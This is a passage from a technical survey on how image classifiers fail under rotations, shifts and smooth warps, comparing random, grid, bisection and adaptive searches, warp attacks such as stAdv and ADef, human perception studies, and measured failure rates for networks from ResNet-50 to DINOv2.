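If a share p of transformations causes a misclassification, k independent random draws will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 89%. With p = 0.01, it is about 10%, and reaching 95% would take 299 draws. If ten random transformations all leave the label correct, a failing share of 25% is still plausible, since ten draws would miss it 6% of the time. After 775 draws without a failure, shares above about 0.4% can be ruled out with 95% confidence.

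The accuracy figures show that p, the share of transformations that make the classifier fail, differs greatly between pictures. If p were the same for every picture, accuracy under the worst of 10 random transformations would equal accuracy under one random transformation raised to the tenth power.

| Ordinary network | One random | Ten random, if all pictures were alike | Ten random, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
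| MNIST | 94.23 | 55 | 73.32 |
| CIFAR10 | 60.93 | 0.7 | 20.13 |
| ImageNet | 63.39 | 1.0 | 47.83 |

The measured accuracy is far higher because failures are concentrated in certain pictures. On ImageNet, the classifier gets 24% of the pictures wrong before any transformation, and many of these probably stay wrong under most transformations, while other pictures seldom fail. Drawing more transformations of pictures that already fail does not uncover new failing pictures.

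Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid points at which each picture failed. Most pictures failed at few points, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more. On MNIST, about a tenth of the originally correct digits failed at that many points, while nearly three quarters failed at one or more on the ordinary network. So most digits that can fail do so in only a small part of the range. If only one of the 775 grid points fails, ten random draws from the grid have a 1.3% chance of including it, which explains why worst-of-10 leaves accuracy at 73% while grid search lowers it to 26%.

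The sampling formula does not include the number of parameters, but a grid grows with that number as quickly as Manitest's does. Adding shear and two scale factors with five values each would turn 775 transformations into 96,875. Barbany Mayor tested this larger affine group on MNIST, with shear up to 20 degrees and scale factors from 0.6 to 1.4. Ten random draws reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.16%, compared with 27.19% for rotations and shifts alone. Random sampling became more effective because a larger share of the range produced errors. Such a wide range also makes it more important to check that people can still read the digits.

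### What a 775-point grid can miss

The grid tests 8 and 10 degrees but nothing in between, so it misses the failures of a network that fails only from 8.2 to 9.8 degrees. The grid points divide the whole range into 30 × 4 × 4 = 480 boxes, each measuring 2 degrees by 1.5 pixels by 1.5 pixels. A failing region could fill nearly all of one box without touching a grid point. It would take up about 0.2% of the range, and 775 random draws would have an 80% chance of finding it.

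The grid can also miss a longer region of failures. Suppose a network failed at every sideways shift between 0.1 and 1.4 pixels, whatever the angle and the vertical shift. These failures would fill 22% of the search range, and ten random draws would find at least one 91% of the time, but the grid would find none. Real failures are unlikely to fall so neatly between grid points. Still, the grid skips whole-pixel shifts of 1 and 2, even though downsampling can make a convolutional network's output change when the image shifts by one pixel.

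For ImageNet, the five shifts along each axis are 12 pixels apart, and all of them are multiples of 4. ResNet-50, the network in the table, halves the resolution twice in its first layers. Apart from effects at the borders, a pure shift by a multiple of 4 pixels only shifts the output of these two steps by a whole number of positions. The unrotated part of the grid therefore cannot expose errors caused by misalignment in those steps.

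Yang and colleagues tested whether their grid was fine enough by rerunning some experiments with 7,500 transformations. Accuracy fell only slightly, so they kept the smaller grid. This suggests that the smaller grid misses few failures on average, at least on the small images they used. But ten times as many points, spread evenly over three parameters, only about halve the spacing, so even the finer grid leaves gaps. Accuracy measured on a grid is always an upper limit on accuracy over the continuous range.

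### Locating a crossing by bisection

A grid or random search can find a transformation that fails, but it doesn't locate where the label first changes on the way there. Bisection can locate a crossing, where the label changes between correct and wrong, using only the labels. Suppose the network labels the original picture correctly but mislabels it when rotated by 24 degrees. The program tests the midpoint, 12 degrees. If the label there is correct, a crossing lies between 12 and 24 degrees. Otherwise, one lies between 0 and 12. The program then repeats the test at the midpoint of the remaining interval. After ten tests, the interval is 24/2¹⁰, or about 0.02, degrees wide.

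When a failure combines a rotation with shifts, the program can scale all three parameters together and should apply the result to the original picture. For example, halving a rotation of 24 degrees with shifts of 3 and −1.5 pixels gives a rotation of 12 degrees with shifts of 1.5 and −0.75 pixels. Averaging the pixel values of the original and transformed pictures would overlay one on the other, producing an image that is not on the orbit.

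The crossing need not be the nearest one. Suppose the network fails between 7 and 9 degrees and again from 20 degrees upwards.

| Angle tested | Label | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | correct | 12 to 24 |
| 18 | correct | 18 to 24 |
| 21 | wrong | 18 to 21 |
| 19.5 | correct | 19.5 to 21 |

Further tests converge on 20 degrees and miss the failures between 7 and 9, because the search discarded everything below 12 degrees after its first test there. Testing every degree outwards from zero would have found the nearer failure at 8, and bisection could then have placed the crossing at 7. One-degree steps would still miss a failure that occurs only between 3.2 and 3.8 degrees, and searching in one direction would miss a failure that needs the opposite rotation. With several parameters, the nearest failure may also lie off the straight line to the one already found, so Manitest searches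 outwards over a grid in all directions.

### Plotting the whole orbit

Zhao and colleagues plot the model's behaviour over the whole orbit, so the pattern of failures is visible without a search for the worst point. They call these NERO plots, for "non-equivariance revealed on orbits". For rotations of a digit, the plot is a closed curve around a centre. Each point's direction from the centre is the angle of rotation, and its distance is the network's confidence in the correct label. A network that is equally confident at every angle produces a circle, and a dent marks the angles where its confidence is lower.

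One comparison used two MNIST networks of the same design, only one of which was trained on rotated digits. For a handwritten 4, that network's curve is almost a perfect circle, while the other network's curve extends far from the center only at small angles. A separate bar chart gives the confidence for every label at a chosen angle. In this chart, the network trained without rotations classifies a 6 turned by 170 degrees as a 9. The network trained with rotations still gives "6" moderate confidence, possibly because handwritten 9s tend to have a straighter stroke.

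Aggregate plots show the accuracy over many pictures at each angle. With 50 images of each digit, the plot for 1 has two lobes, at 0 and 180 degrees, because a 1 looks much the same upside down. These averages can hide failures. If each of ten pictures fails at a different one of ten angles, the aggregate plot is a circle at 90% accuracy, although the worst-case accuracy is zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore link the aggregate plot to the plots for individual pictures through a scatterplot that places pictures with similar failure patterns close together.

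Shifts have two parameters, so their plots are heatmaps. One example uses Faster R-CNN, an object detector that draws boxes around the objects it finds, and moves the object by up to 64 pixels along each axis. Some dark spots appear in the heatmap because the detector proposes three boxes for the object, one of them good, and a small shift changes which box has the highest confidence. This resembles an input crossing a classifier's decision boundary.

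If nobody has labelled the pictures, the method can use a consensus instead. For object detection, the program shifts each predicted box back by the amount it shifted the picture, then averages the boxes. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the resulting heatmap closely resembles the one based on the true box. But a consensus measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake everywhere on the orbit would look perfect.

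### Searches that learn from earlier results

Random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier draws to choose later ones. Several newer methods do, and some combine sampling with gradients. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), which searches over the position and orientation of three-dimensional objects, first tries ten random poses at each of 30 distances, then starts a gradient search from the pose that gives the desired wrong label the highest probability. A similar search over rotations and shifts could start from whichever of ten random transformations the classifier handles worst. If it kept the most harmful transformation found so far, it could never do worse than those ten draws.

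*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) chooses the starting point by Bayesian optimisation, because a random start may land among transformations with little effect. A statistical model fitted to the losses measured so far predicts the loss at untested transformations and how uncertain each prediction is. The program next tests the transformation with the largest expected improvement, which favours those where the predicted loss is high or the uncertainty large. Gradient steps then refine the result.

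An evolution strategy needs no gradients. Barbany Mayor used a simple one on MNIST, within the usual range of rotations and shifts. The program keeps the worst transformation found so far and draws a new one from a bell curve around it. If the new one is at least as bad, it becomes the centre of the next draw and the curve widens by half. Otherwise the curve narrows by about a tenth.

| Search, ordinary MNIST network | Accuracy (%) |
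|---|---|
| Worst of 10 random draws | 27.19 |
| Evolution strategy, 10 steps | 37.61 |
| Evolution strategy, 100 steps | 37.87 |
| Grid of 775 | 0.00 |

The adaptive search did worse than random sampling with the same number of steps, and running it for ten times as many steps made no difference. Barbany Mayor suggests that sampling from a bell curve seldom reaches the extremes of the range, where most failures lie. The grid found a failure for every digit, so a search that kept sampling widely for 100 steps should have found many more than this one did. The adaptive search probably settled around poor candidates. These results come from a single small network design, averaged over three training runs. They also show why random sampling is worth including as a baseline. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) describes it as often very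 strong.

In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to adaptive search. They tested Jev, a model that answers questions about pictures with structured outputs, such as a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Their search starts from a set of preset transformations and ranks them by the number of wrong answers, then by how close the other answers came to being wrong. It makes new candidates by changing one or two parameters of a high-ranking transformation, combining two high-ranking ones, or trying one far from all earlier attempts.

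For rotation, perspective and mirroring, fixed transformations changed 29.3% of the correct multiple-choice answers, and adding the search raised this to 52.2%. Some gain was certain, because the search keeps every success of the fixed transformations and tries others too. Much of the gain may not require a separate search for each picture, since a single geometric setting, chosen on training pictures and then frozen, changed 36.8% of the answers on new ones.

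A fairer test of adaptivity removes the feedback but keeps the query budget. When Zeng and colleagues did this, the success rate averaged over all question types fell from 50.75% to 38.63%, and the mean number of queries per picture rose from 7.2 to 13.6. When they removed the far-away attempts instead, the success rate fell to 45.30%, which they attribute to local optima. These averages also cover misleading text, false evidence and distracting marks, so feedback could help more or less with geometric changes alone.

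The same kind of search can also repair mistakes. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to turn a rotated three-dimensional shape back into a pose that a fixed model recognises. The method has no labels, so it ranks candidates by the model's confidence and a term that discourages harmful changes. Searching for failures is easier because the original label shows whether the model has misclassified a candidate.

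## Smooth image warps with many parameters

A rotation combined with a shift moves every pixel according to the same three numbers. A warp can instead give each pixel its own small displacement, which raises the number of parameters for a CIFAR10 photograph from 3 to 2,048. Gradient searches missed most failures over rotations and shifts, but they find a failure for almost every picture when searching over such warps. However, a warp with enough freedom can change pixel values much as a pixel-space attack does, and then it no longer tests geometry.

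### Displacement fields

A displacement field τ assigns a vector τ(p) = (Δu, Δv) to each pixel position p. The warped image is

x^τ(p) = x(p + τ(p)).

For each pixel in the new image, the field gives the offset to the point in the original where the pixel gets its colour. If that point lies between pixels, the value is interpolated. A constant field shifts the whole image. A rotation about the centre is the field τ(p) = R⁻¹p − p, where R is the rotation matrix, so its vectors get longer towards the edges. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) measures the size of a field by its longest vector. A size of 0.6 means no pixel takes its colour from more than 0.6 pixels away.

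Warps of a continuous image form a group if each map p → p + τ(p) is smooth, covers the whole picture and has a smooth inverse. Warping first by τ and then by σ gives the combined displacement σ(p) + τ(p + σ(p)), which is close to the sum of the two fields only when they are small or vary slowly. A map that folds has no inverse. For example, if points move only along their row, a continuous map must fold to swap the colours of two neighbouring pixels through displacements of +1 and −1 while the other pixels stay in place. A map cannot fold if the displacements of any two points always differ by less than some fixed fraction of the distance between the points.

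The warps allowed in an attack usually do not form a group. If each warp can move a point by up to 3 pixels, two in succession can move it by 6, which exceeds the limit. Alaifari and colleagues require only that their fields take no pixel's value from outside the image. This allows a field that takes every pixel's value from the same point, which produces a single flat colour that no further warp can undo.

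Even the true group contains warps that change the label. A smooth invertible warp can bend a 1 into a 2 or a 5, though not into a 0, because it can't create a loop. Warp searches therefore need a search range too, with limits on both how far and how unevenly pixels move.

### stAdv: a penalty on uneven movement

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced the attack known as stAdv. It picks a wrong label t and minimises the sum of two terms. The first is

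max( max f_j(x^τ) − f_t(x^τ), 0 ), with the inner maximum over all labels j other than t.

This is positive while some other label beats t and zero once t has the highest score, so the attack gains nothing by going far beyond the boundary. The second term is 0.05 times the total variation of the field,

Σ |τ(p) − τ(q)|, summed over all pixels p and their neighbours q.

With four neighbours per pixel, swapping two adjacent pixels in an otherwise unmoved picture gives a total variation of 16, which adds 0.8 to the loss. The swap lowers the loss only if it improves the score difference by more than 0.8. The penalty depends only on how much the movement differs between neighbouring pixels. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, a constant field has no total variation, so stAdv could shift the whole picture by 3 pixels without any penalty.

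Xiao and colleagues minimise the sum with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate curvature and choose better steps. stAdv made three small MNIST networks assign the chosen wrong label to between 99.95% and 100% of digits. On CIFAR10 it succeeded on 99.56% of pictures for a ResNet-32 and 98.84% for a larger wide ResNet-34. The displacements concentrate along the edges of the main object.

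In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues tuned the penalty weight to keep the warps small and reported the root-mean-square displacement without giving a unit. The figures are 0.052 for MNIST, 0.0028 for CIFAR10 and 0.0002 for photographs 299 pixels wide. They are probably fractions of the image width, which would make them about 1.5, 0.09 and 0.06 pixels. If they were in pixels, the warp would change a typical CIFAR10 pixel value by at most about one of its 255 steps, which is hardly enough to fool a network.

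They also tested the warped pictures on adversarially trained networks, and between 28% and 50% fooled them. Two pixel-space attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time on the defended MNIST networks and 23% on the CIFAR10 ones. The paper's wording suggests that the warps came from attacks on the undefended networks, so an attack aimed directly at the defended ones should do better. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) ran stAdv against ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50s. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 4.8% on CIFAR10 and from 81.7% to 4.6% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Networks trained on stAdv's warps kept accuracies of 53.9% and 65.3%.

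Xiao and colleagues also tested blurring as a defence, averaging each 3 by 3 block of pixels before classification. This restored the correct label for 59% to 80% of the warped digits and about half of the warped CIFAR10 images. When they included the averaging step in the network under attack, stAdv's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

### ADef: the smallest field that reaches the boundary

ADef applies the idea of DeepFool to displacements instead of pixel values. Let D(x) be the score of the original label minus the score of some other label k. A small displacement of pixel p changes D by about d(p) · τ(p), where

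d(p) = Σ (∂D/∂x_c(p)) ∇x_c(p), summed over the colour channels c.

The first factor is the classifier's sensitivity to that pixel value, and the second is how quickly the colour changes around p. The second factor is zero in flat regions, where moving a pixel has no effect, so the fields found by ADef, like those of stAdv, concentrate on edges.

To reach the boundary, the changes at all the pixels must add up to −D(x). That is one equation with thousands of unknowns, and the solution with the smallest sum of squared displacements is

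τ(p) = −D(x) d(p) / Σ |d(q)|², with the sum over all pixels q.

Suppose D, the margin of the horse photograph, is 1.8, and moving any one of 100 edge pixels by one pixel in its best direction would lower D by 0.3. The denominator is then 100 × 0.3² = 9, and each of these pixels moves by 1.8 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.06 pixels. Together these movements lower D by 100 × 0.3 × 0.06 = 1.8.

This field can be jagged, so ADef smooths it with a Gaussian blur S. It computes α = Sd and uses

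τ = −D(x) Sα / Σ |α(q)|².

The smoothed field satisfies the same equation because the blur weights are symmetric, which makes Σ d · S(Sd) equal to Σ |Sd|². Smoothing makes the displacements larger, but to first order they still reach the boundary.

ADef computes such a field for several labels k, applies the one whose longest vector is shortest, and repeats this on the warped image until the predicted label changes. It uses one measure of size to choose between fields and minimises a different one when computing each field, so a successful run may not find the smallest possible warp.

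Alaifari and colleagues counted a run as successful if the label changed and the sum of the fields from all rounds moved no pixel by more than 3 pixels. The averages in the table cover only successful runs. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Network | Data | Success (%) | Longest displacement (pixels) | Largest change in a pixel value | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | MNIST | 99.85 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
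| MNIST-B | MNIST | 99.51 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 98.94 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 99.78 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 4.2 |

On ImageNet, ADef changed the classifier's label by moving pixels little more than half a pixel, even though it targeted only the label with the second-highest probability. This changed pixel values by about six times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. MNIST digits needed longer displacements, although the images are at most an eighth as wide.

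Alaifari and colleagues report results for adversarially trained networks only on MNIST. When the networks were trained against PGD at radius 0.3, ADef succeeded on 6.67% of digits for MNIST-A and 20.35% for MNIST-B. When they were trained against ADef itself, ADef still succeeded on 54.16% and 45.07%, and PGD changed the label of every digit. The low success rates after PGD training are a weak guarantee of robustness, because ADef moves toward the nearest decision boundary and does not search the 3-pixel range for the most damaging warp.

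### Why gradients work better here

A displacement field avoids two likely problems with gradient search over rotations and shifts: pixels move far across edges, and there are too few directions for escaping a local maximum. It can change the classifier's label before any pixel has moved by a whole pixel, so the slope at the start stays informative for most of the distance. The small effects of thousands of displacements also add up, as in a pixel-space attack.

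ADef's four to seven rounds fit this account. The earlier version of ManiFool also fits it, because it succeeded far more often on MNIST with affine or projective transformations than with shifts alone.

Sun, Li and Lin (2021) offer more direct evidence in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*. They combined an affine transformation with a displacement field and plotted the loss on CIFAR10 around the starting point and around the maximum that the search found. Both surfaces look regular, unlike the many-peaked surfaces for rotations and shifts. However, each plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, so there may be obstacles in other directions.

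Smoothing the warp gives another test, because a wider blur makes neighbouring pixels move together and leaves fewer independent parameters. Alaifari and colleagues varied the blur width on Inception-v3.

| Standard deviation of the blur (pixels) | Success (%) | Longest displacement (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.94 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.91 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.66 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.54 | 1.17 |

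The success rate falls as the freedom shrinks, which fits the explanation, but worse gradients need not be the cause. Smooth warps need longer displacements, so more of them exceed the 3-pixel limit, which Alaifari and colleagues consider strict for smooth fields. There may also be fewer failures to find. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) compares how strongly networks react to random smooth warps and to random changes in general. In the best architectures, training made the networks relatively less sensitive to the warps on every dataset tested. Testing random warps of equal smoothness would help separate these causes, but Alaifari and colleagues did not try it.

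### How a warp turns into a pixel attack

In a greyscale image, moving one pixel's sampling point changes only that pixel's value, at a rate set by the local contrast. Each pixel with some contrast around it therefore adds an independent direction to the tangent space. This space has at most three dimensions for rotations and shifts, but for free displacement fields it includes nearly all of pixel space except the flat regions. In a colour image, two displacement components control three colour values at each pixel, so the tangent space can have at most 2,048 of the 3,072 dimensions. With so many dimensions, the distinction between moving along the orbit and leaving it has little meaning.

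Larger displacements allow more warps. With a limit of 3 pixels and no smoothness requirement, each pixel can copy its value from any of 29 pixels, including itself. With no limit on distance, a program can redraw a 4 as a 7 by having each pixel copy a white or black pixel, whichever the 7 needs at that position.

A strict smoothness limit prevents this. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020), which computes guarantees against warps, limits how long the displacements can be and, separately, how much they can differ between adjacent pixels. If that difference must be less than one pixel, adjacent pixels cannot trade places. The penalty in stAdv discourages such swaps but does not rule them out.

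Researchers disagree about how smooth stAdv's warps are in practice. Xiao and colleagues describe them as locally smooth. Sun and colleagues found that, whatever weight they gave the penalty, the attack tends to rearrange pixels locally, especially where colours change sharply. Both groups judge this from example pictures.

If free warps behave like pixel changes, training against PGD should also help against them. Sun and colleagues tested this with a displacement-field attack and a six-parameter affine attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over several attack strengths.

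| Data | Field attack, ordinary network | Field attack, PGD-trained | Affine attack, ordinary network | Affine attack, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.36 | 38.23 | 16.70 | 12.77 |
| CIFAR10 | 9.34 | 72.29 | 57.28 | 18.94 |
| Caltech-256 | 34.59 | 87.96 | 49.73 | 21.71 |

On all three datasets, PGD training raised accuracy under the field attack and lowered it under the affine attack. The affine result agrees with the trade-off that Kamath and colleagues reported for rotations. For this comparison, however, Sun and colleagues replaced the field attack's smoothness penalty with a limit on each displacement component, which makes the attack more like PGD. PGD training also protected far less against the stAdv attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, which left ℓ∞-trained networks with less than 5% accuracy.

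Networks trained on warps can also remain vulnerable to attacks that change pixel values directly. A CIFAR10 network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on stAdv warps had 0.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, and PGD completely defeated the ADef-trained MNIST networks. One likely reason is that warps can't add noise to a plain sky or a black background, so a network trained only on warps never encounters such changes. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the ImageNet-100 pictures vulnerable to stAdv only partly overlap with those vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks.

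### Do people still see the original class?

Xiao and colleagues showed people a photograph beside its warped version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The 93 participants gave 2,740 answers and chose the warped version in 47% of them, where 50% would mean nobody could tell the difference.

With more time, people notice stAdv's warps. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave more than 20 participants 100 seconds per picture, let them zoom in, and asked whether it was the same as the original beside it. The participants flagged more than 90% of the stAdv pictures. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and chose stAdv's settings themselves, so the comparison may be biased against it. Networks also fail on warps that people seldom notice. Liu and colleagues' own attack, which limits the displacements and warps only the main object, fooled each of five ImageNet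 networks, two of them vision transformers, on at least 99.86% of pictures, yet people judged 89% of its pictures to be unmodified.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a third procedure. They showed participants the original and the altered picture one after the other, for a second each, with a blank screen between them. They used the answers to choose attack limits at which warps, pixel noise and colour changes were about equally noticeable.

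None of these studies asked people what the warped images showed. Realism and similarity are only indirect evidence that the class is unchanged. This evidence is fairly strong for photographs with displacements below one pixel but weaker for digits, where an average displacement of over one pixel is large compared with a pen stroke a few pixels wide. Alaifari and colleagues ran no human study, and they note that some warped digits take on features of the digit named by the new label, such as a 4 whose top curves towards that of a 9. A labelling test like the one Tramèr and colleagues ran on altered digits would show which of these label changes are errors.

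### Warp attacks in 2026

In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) return to a small number of parameters, with a warp that imitates wrinkles in cloth or paper. The warp adds up ripples of three sizes around random centres to form an imaginary height map, then moves each pixel in proportion to the map's slope. A genetic algorithm adjusts the strength, number, spacing and decay of the ripples by recombining and mutating the best candidates, using up to 350 trials per picture and no gradients from the network.

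The search targeted four versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it with text descriptions. On 300 photographs, the warps lowered the four versions' accuracy from 97% to 43%, 98% to 58%, 98% to 66% and 93% to 42%. The warped pictures also lowered the accuracy of models that answer questions about images, although the search had used only CLIP. For example, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 68% to 45%.

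The method also multiplies the brightness by a factor as low as 0.4, so warping isn't the only cause. In the same test, separate attacks using shadows or natural light lowered accuracy by at most 16 points, which suggests that the geometric part matters most. The evidence that the pictures still look natural is weak, because they were rated by GPT-4o rather than people, and the scores fell from 3.65 for the originals to between 2.29 and 2.72. The target models are also old by 2026 standards, with the newest dating from early 2024.

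*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) transforms pictures while computing a pixel-space attack, so that the attack also works on networks other than the one used to compute it. Dense elastic warps gave a success rate below 70%, more than 10 points lower than the paper's perspective transformations, which keep straight lines straight. The paper argues that free warps destroy the structure of the picture and make the gradients unreliable. Those gradients are with respect to pixel values, so this does not contradict ADef's success with gradients with respect to displacements.

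*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) trains a network to produce displacement fields that harm the performance of a program that outlines objects. The training procedure warps the correct outline with the same field as the picture. A class label can't be warped, so a warp used on a classifier's input has to be mild enough that the label stays correct.

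## Failure rates measured on image classifiers

Failure rates for rotations and shifts are easier to interpret than for free warps, because a tilt of 30 degrees or a shift of 3 pixels is easy to picture. The best-known rates come from convolutional networks of the late 2010s. Researchers have since tested vision transformers and large pretrained models, often with shifts of only a few pixels.

### Rotations and shifts, 2017 to 2019

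Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary networks with augmented ones, which were trained on a randomly rotated and shifted copy of each picture. Training and testing both used rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Random" means one random transformation per picture, and "worst" means the worst one on a grid.

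| Network | Unaltered | Random shift | Worst shift | Random rotation | Worst rotation | Random both | Worst both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 98.61 | 89.80 | 95.68 | 70.98 | 94.23 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53 | 99.47 | 98.66 | 99.34 | 98.23 | 99.35 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.62 | 88.54 | 66.17 | 75.36 | 24.71 | 60.93 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR10, augmented | 90.02 | 91.76 | 79.01 | 91.14 | 76.33 | 90.92 | 58.90 |
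| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96 | 73.24 | 60.42 | 67.90 | 44.98 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 70.27 | 45.72 | 69.28 | 47.25 | 68.60 | 32.90 |

These accuracies also reflect pictures that the network got wrong before any transformation. The attack success rate leaves those out. If A₀ is the accuracy on unaltered pictures and A_w the accuracy under the worst transformation, the rate is

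(A₀ − A_w) / A₀.

The formula is exact here because the grid includes a rotation of 0 degrees with no shift, so an image that is misclassified before any transformation also counts as misclassified in the worst case. The next table gives the resulting success rates in per cent.

| Network | Shift | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 9.6 | 28.5 | 73.8 |
| MNIST, augmented | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
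| CIFAR10, ordinary | 28.6 | 73.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR10, augmented | 12.2 | 15.2 | 34.6 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 20.5 | 40.8 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 30.7 | 28.4 | 50.1 |

On MNIST, many failures need a rotation and a shift together. Of the digits that the ordinary network classifies correctly, at most 38% fail under a shift alone or a rotation alone. The combined search finds a failure for 74%, so at least 36% fail only under a rotation and a shift together.

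Standard training on CIFAR10 and ImageNet uses randomly cropped images, so the ordinary networks were already trained on some shifted images. Without the random crops, the combined success rate rises from 59% to 77% on ImageNet and from 97% to 98% on CIFAR10.

Random and worst-case results differ most strikingly for the augmented CIFAR10 network. Its accuracy under a random rotation and shift is 90.92%, slightly higher than on unaltered pictures. A test with one random transformation per picture would therefore show no loss, yet the grid search finds a failure for more than a third of the pictures the network classifies correctly.

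On ImageNet, augmentation hardly helped. It raised accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift by 1.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10. The search's success rate fell from 59% to 50%, mainly because the augmented network had fewer correct answers to lose. Under the worst shift alone, the augmented network's accuracy was 45.72%, compared with 60.42% for the ordinary network. The augmented network did better on randomly transformed photographs than on unaltered ones, probably because nearly every photograph it trained on was tilted and had black corners.

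### Why a one-pixel shift can change the label

A one-pixel shift, far smaller than these search ranges, can change the predicted label. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, attribute this to aliasing, which Zhang's max-pooling example showed in one dimension.

Deep networks downsample several times. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor for InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so its architecture guarantees an unchanged output for only one in 60², or 3,600, shifts. The network averages each feature over all positions before it chooses a label, so other shifts also leave the output unchanged if each feature's total stays the same.

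Blurring before downsampling helps, but later layers can undo the benefit. For example, a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 spreads a single 1 in a row of zeros over five positions. Keeping every second value then gives either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on where the 1 was. Both add up to 8, so the total no longer depends on the position. But if the next layer passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. Azulay and Weiss tested networks with Zhang's blurring layers and found that a one-pixel shift could still change the label about 15% of the time.

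Their most direct evidence for aliasing comes from two small CIFAR10 networks, one with downsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but only the one without downsampling gave the same prediction after every shift, even for shrunken pictures on a black background, which it had never seen in training. This design requires too much computation for large photographs.

To find out how common such failures are, Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained ImageNet networks on 1,000 pictures with four kinds of one-pixel change:

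- cutting a random square out of the photograph and moving the square by one pixel diagonally
- shrinking the photograph, placing it on a black background and moving it by one pixel
- doing the same with a background filled in from nearby pixels
- leaving the shrunken photograph in place and enlarging it by one pixel.

Three networks from the PyTorch library changed their label for 6% to 7% of pictures with the moving square and for 18% to 20% on the black background. For a ResNet-50 from another library, Keras, the rates were 14% with the moving square and 29% on the black background, about 2 and 1.5 times those of the PyTorch ResNet-50. Azulay and Weiss fixed the one-pixel change in advance rather than searching for one that altered the label, so taking the worst of several such changes would give higher rates.

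Training with random crops teaches a network to ignore such shifts mainly on typical photographs. ImageNet photographs tend to have a centred subject that fills the frame. For example, nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of a test picture that closely resembled training pictures. It changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical pictures, even with the moving square, which resembles the crops used in training. The rate was also higher for smaller embedded photographs, at about 10% when the photograph was close to the network's input size and about 30% for modern networks when it was less than half that width.

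### Newer networks under small shifts

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) asked whether far larger training sets had solved the problem. They cut a 224-pixel-wide window from a 256-pixel photograph and moved the window by a few whole pixels. One strip of the scene leaves the picture and another enters, as when a camera turns slightly. This requires no black border or interpolation between pixels. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose main object stays visible in every window.

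Shifman and Weiss also looked at the embedding, a vector of 512 to 2,048 numbers that a network computes from a picture and that other programs can use. To judge whether a shift changes the embedding noticeably, they use the embedding to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. They count a failure if the shifted photograph has a different match from the original. The table gives the percentage of failures.

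| Network | Label, random 1-pixel shift | Label, worst 1-pixel shift | Label, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Nearest picture, random 1-pixel shift | Nearest picture, worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 30.2 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 34.8 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 1.0 | 2.7 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 10.2 |

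ConvNeXt-L is a newer convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels in the usual way. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on two billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 does clearly better than ResNet-50, but so does ConvNeXt-L, which was trained on far less data. The alias-free design from *Alias-Free Convnets* changes its label least often, though the gap to ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 is small at nine pixels.

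Shifman and Weiss report that in state-of-the-art models, a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of pictures. They count a picture if the worst such shift changes which other picture is nearest to it in the embedding. This test is strict, because a minute change in the embedding can swap two pictures that are almost equally similar. A shift can also change the embedding without changing the label, although it can't change the label without changing the embedding. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changes the label of only 6.6% of pictures, and a random one changes 2.4%.

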